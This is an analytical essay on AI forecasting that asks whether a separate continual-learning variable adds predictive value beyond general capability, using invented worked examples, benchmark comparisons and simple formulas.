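To check whether a forecast needs a separate variable for continual learning, let G be a system's general capability, for example its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and let L be its ability to learn from experience. Y is the outcome the forecaster cares about, such as the share of six-month jobs that an AI system can do alone. Adding L to a forecast that already uses G helps only if all of these are true:

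- G doesn't already predict L. If every system with a given G learned equally well, L would add nothing.
- Y depends on L even when G stays the same. Two systems with equal G and different L have to get different results.
- Someone can measure L or project it. Otherwise the forecaster is only adding a guess.

The answer can differ from one Y to another. L hardly matters for exam scores but may matter a lot for six-month jobs.

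### Equal scores, unequal jobs

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two models have the same G, and on the first day of a new job each has a 1% chance of making a mistake that ruins the job. One model learns, so its daily risk halves at the end of every month. The other model's risk stays at 1%. With 21 working days in a month, their chances of avoiding a ruinous mistake are:

| Length of the work | Model that learns | Model that doesn't |
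|---|---|---|
| One day | 99% | 99% |
| One month | 81% | 81% |
| Three months | 69% | 53% |
| Six months | 66% | 28% |

The six-month figure for the model that doesn't learn is 0.99¹²⁶. The figure for the model that learns is 0.99²¹ × 0.995²¹ × 0.9975²¹ and so on, with one term for each month. The two models would score the same on any test that lasts a month or less. If the learner improved a little every day, it would pull ahead sooner, but the two would still score the same on one-day tasks.

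A higher G can make up for a lack of learning. The model that never learns would match the other on six-month jobs if its risk were 0.33% a day from the start. People who rely on frequent retraining are in effect betting that developers will release models with that lower risk soon enough.

### Three ways learning could develop

In another example with invented numbers, a forecaster wants to predict what share of six-month jobs a model will complete two years from now. She expects a 1% risk of failure on the first day, based on the trend in G. She also expects that risk to halve every month, based on how earlier models learned as their scores rose, so she forecasts that the model will complete 66% of the jobs.

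| What happens to L | Monthly fall in risk | Six-month jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| It rises with G, as expected | 50% | 66% |
| It improves half as much as expected | 25% | 50% |
| It jumps after a new method | 90% | 79% |

If L rises with G, her forecast is right, and measuring L would not have changed it.

If L lags, her forecast is 16 points too high. Once someone has measured a steady lag, she can correct for it fairly easily by applying a discount to G to get L. The danger is that nobody has measured it, and she would have no reason to suspect her forecast for six-month jobs because her predictions for one-day tasks would all be right.

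If L jumps, her forecast is 13 points too low, and a forecast that assumed no learning would be 51 points too low. She can't predict the date of such a jump from past values of G, so she needs a separate estimate of how likely it is. If she gives it a one in four chance and otherwise expects the lag, her average forecast is 57%. But neither outcome is 57%, so she would do better to report both outcomes with their probabilities.

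A new method has broken the trend in G before. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The best non-reasoning model that month scored 132.7. Adding 6 points a year to that score would have given a forecast of about 143 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

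This precedent gives only limited support for a separate variable. A variable for reasoning could have helped a forecaster in early 2024, but a year later reasoning had already raised benchmark scores, so G was enough again. Continual learning might not be reflected in G in the same way, because most benchmarks don't measure whether a model carries lessons from one task to the next.

### Learning gains beside general capability

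Continual Learning Bench allows a small comparison of G and L. The table pairs Epoch AI's index scores with the gains Asawa and colleagues measured when each model kept its full history in context.

| Model | Index score (90% interval) | Learning gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 151.7 (150.5 to 153.4) | 16.4% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.2 (149.9 to 154.3) | 25.4% ± 3.6 |
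| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 (152.5 to 157.1) | 6.2% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 (154.1 to 157.7) | 19.5% ± 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 (154.6 to 158.4) | 20.1% ± 9.1 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.14, but five models are too few to show whether G and L are related. The 95% interval runs from about −0.91 to 0.85, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. Without Sonnet 4.6, the correlation becomes +0.28. The models also span less than five points in G, or about four months of progress at the recent rate, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to see.

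Comparing pairs of models with similar index scores is more informative. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are within half a point of each other, yet Sonnet gained 9 percentage points more (margin of error about 5). Opus 4.7 gained 13 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro (margin about 6). These differences are probably too large to be chance variation between runs. However, the margins don't account for the choice of tasks, and a different six series might have favoured other models.

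How well a model learns can also depend on its memory system. In one of the six series on the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain with Snorkel AI, GPT-5.4 gained 26.4 points with its full history and 0.02 with ACE, although G was the same in both cases. A forecaster who uses L therefore has to specify the memory system, and a forecast for the best available system should use each model's highest gain.

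A system's final score doesn't measure how much it learned. Asawa and colleagues put all systems on one scale by comparing their results with those of GPT-5.4 without history. With a notepad, GPT-5.4 scored 8.0 on that scale and Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5, although Sonnet's learning gain was more than twice as large. GPT-5.4 scored higher because it started from a better position. The leaderboard figures have since been revised, and Sonnet is now ahead on both score and gain, so even the order of two systems can change when researchers recalculate.

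The same problem affects EBR-bench, Epoch AI's board game test. Epoch AI publishes a chart of each model's game score against its index score, with a line for the score predicted from the index. A model above the line plays better than its general capability implies, but it may have played well from the start. Since September 2026, Epoch has analysed the learning gains internally instead of publishing charts of them, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the gains follow G.

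What Epoch has reported fits the idea that L rises with G. Models showed no measurable gain in July, while newer and more capable ones gained between two and five objectives by October. But Epoch now runs each model only five times per setting. If scores typically varied by two objectives from run to run (an assumption), the standard error of one model's learning gain would be:

2 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 1.3 objectives

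A gain of two or three objectives would then be only about twice its standard error. The difference between one model's gain of five and another's gain of two and a half would be only 1.4 times its standard error. Epoch also changed the models' instructions and banned a card during those months, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

### Evidence from wider comparisons

Comparisons across a wider range of ability tend to find a stronger link. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) tested models from the Qwen2.5 family on six competitive games, with and without records of past games. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, generally played worse with the records, while those with 14 and 32 billion weights improved in most games. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of scientific ideas, measured how much 28 models gained from tools rather than from experience. Those gains had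 a correlation of 0.69 with the models' ability without tools, and the weakest quarter did worse with tools. The 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.43 to 0.85, narrow enough to be useful. A study of learning gains would need a similar number of models, since an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 requires about 29.

There is also older evidence for treating L separately. *EvaLearn* (2025) gave models problems in sequence and found that some models with similar ability on separate problems differed widely in how well they learned from the sequence. Which models learned best also depended on the subject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved a lot with experience in logic, for example, but GPT-4o learned better in mathematics. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that even models that scored well on ordinary benchmarks improved at word-based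 games more slowly and less steadily than people did. Both studies are from June 2025, and models have since become much better at learning some games.

These results can all be true because, across a wide range of models, the more capable ones usually learn better, while models of similar capability still differ in how well they learn. A company choosing between two current assistants should therefore look at L separately. A forecaster predicting the best systems in five years has less need to, because G will have changed far more by then than it varies between today's leading models. But her forecast relies on the relationship between G and L holding outside the measured range.

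ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) makes the best case that L can be projected. The researchers chose 18 long tasks on which models' first attempts scored about the same, roughly 7 out of 100, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. That improvement grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A trend fitted to the leading models doubles about every three months. It can't continue for long on this test, because no model can gain more than about 93 points.

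Part of that improvement comes from having more attempts, so the researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. One continuous run averaged 43.0, while the best of six two-hour runs, with everything erased between runs, averaged 36.1. Since both used the same model, this is direct evidence that Y can depend on retained experience even when G stays the same, at least over twelve hours.

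On the full set of 134 tasks, GLM-5.1 improved by 11.4 points between the second hour and the twelfth, and GPT-5.4 improved by 9.6, though GPT-5.4 scores more than five points higher on Epoch's index. Technical problems may have held GPT-5.4 back. Across the five models in this experiment, the correlation between index score and later improvement is +0.63, but the interval again includes zero.

EdgeBench also fits a formula to the average score after *t* hours:

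S(*t*) = S_max ÷ (1 + (*t*_mid ÷ *t*)^β)

S_max is the highest score the model approaches, *t*_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β is how steeply it improves. When the researchers fitted this formula to the first six and a half hours, it predicted the rest of the twelve to within one point on average. But six months of work is about 1,000 hours, and a real job keeps producing new things to learn. With an invented ceiling of 60, a midpoint of one hour and a β of 0.6, the score would be 49 after twelve hours and 59 after 1,000. A system at the wholesale company might do better than the formula predicts if new information kept raising the ceiling, or worse if the database change in April made its earlier lessons useless.

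### Counting the same progress twice

A separate term for continual learning can make a forecast worse, because longer contexts, better notes and more frequent releases have already contributed to the trends that forecasters extend. In EdgeBench, Opus 4.8 could use the same files and notes with either context window, but after two hours it scored 5.8 points higher with 1 million tokens than with 200,000. The gap was still 4.4 points after twelve hours. Lengthening the context window can therefore raise benchmark scores, and G with them.

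Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks are closely correlated. Companies may work on many subjects separately and improve them all in each release, or there may be an underlying general ability. It also suggests that progress on the index may come largely from systems reasoning coherently over longer contexts. If so, G already measures part of what people mean by L.

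Suppose that 3 of the 14 points the index gains each year come from longer contexts and better notes. A forecaster who extends the whole trend and then adds 3 points a year for continual learning counts those 3 points twice. After three years, her forecast is 9 points too high, or nearly eight months of progress.

She can avoid this by adding only the part of L that G doesn't predict:

forecast of Y = *a* + *b* × G + *c* × (L − L expected from G)

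Here *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers she estimates from past results. If models with a certain score typically gain 18% from experience, a model that gains 25% gets credit for only the extra 7 points. She can't yet estimate *c* for six-month jobs, because nobody has published results for enough systems on jobs that long.

### Thresholds that no system has crossed

Someone who favours a separate term can reply that past trends contain no information about a threshold no system has reached. Suppose each lesson a system learns leads it to *k* further lessons on average. If *k* is below 1, a single lesson eventually produces an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) lessons, including itself, which is two when *k* is 0.5 and ten when *k* is 0.9. Once *k* reaches 1, the average total has no limit. A forecaster who had seen only the totals of two and ten would expect more growth but would have no reason to expect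 the total to become unlimited.

The data show small signs of thresholds. Experience from past games made the smallest Qwen model worse and larger ones better, so it became useful at some model size in between. Averages can hide such changes. The average curves in EdgeBench are very smooth, but on individual tasks models often made no progress for hours and then improved suddenly.

But people can claim an uncrossed threshold for any missing ability, so the argument is useful only if it comes with a sign that the threshold is near. For learning that builds on itself, a good sign would be gains that keep growing as a system gets more practice. The models that played 18 games of Earthborne Rangers instead of ten gained little from the extra eight, which counts against their being close to such a threshold. Epoch AI has stopped these longer runs, so it may not notice when this changes.

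### Three variables instead of one

A single L also combines abilities that can change separately. Asawa and colleagues divide each system's gain into stability, which is how well it uses old lessons when conditions change, and plasticity, which is how quickly it learns under the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so nearly all its gain came from practice under the same conditions. The wholesale company would notice this difference in April, even if the two systems had the same total gain.

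For forecasting, it may be more useful to divide L into the delay before a system can use a lesson, how much it learns from each unit of experience, and the share of its experience that it can use at all. Multiplying the last two by the earlier formula for the cost of delay gives the rough benefit over a job:

share × efficiency × (1 − delay ÷ length of job)²

The table applies this with invented numbers. An efficiency of 1 means learning as much from each experience as a skilled person would. The benefit is a percentage of what that person would gain with no delay and full access.

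| Method | Delay | Share | Efficiency | Benefit, 180 days | Benefit, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining alone | 120 days | 20% | 1.0 | 2% | 17% |
| Persistent notes | 1 day | 60% | 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| Nightly weight updates | 1 day | 90% | 0.3 | 27% | 27% |

The variables multiply, so improving one helps little if another is very low. Halving the delay for retraining would raise its benefit over 180 days from 2% to 9%. Even with no delay, the benefit could not exceed 20% unless the developer got access to more of the customer's experience. Notes already have almost no delay, so a model that learned better from each task would increase their benefit much more than a shorter delay would.

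The three variables also have different causes, which makes them easier to project. Anyone can estimate the delay from published data cut-offs and release dates, and a developer can shorten it by changing its schedule. Efficiency depends mostly on research. ARC Prize's reported action counts are one measure of efficiency. The usable share depends on what people record, what customers allow, and whether the system can store the lesson in the form it uses. A new training method could therefore make learning far more efficient without changing what a developer may collect.

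Each added variable also adds a source of error. If the forecaster's estimates of three variables could each be off by a factor of 1.5, their product could be off by a factor of 3.4. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, but the product would still typically be off by a factor of about two. With so few measurements of learning available, she may only be able to justify a single L with a wide range for now.

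The formula also treats the variables as independent. They aren't when a developer pools experience from many customers, because the volume of experience can then make up for low efficiency. The formula is therefore better for estimating what an assistant learns about one wholesaler than what a model learns about the wholesale trade.
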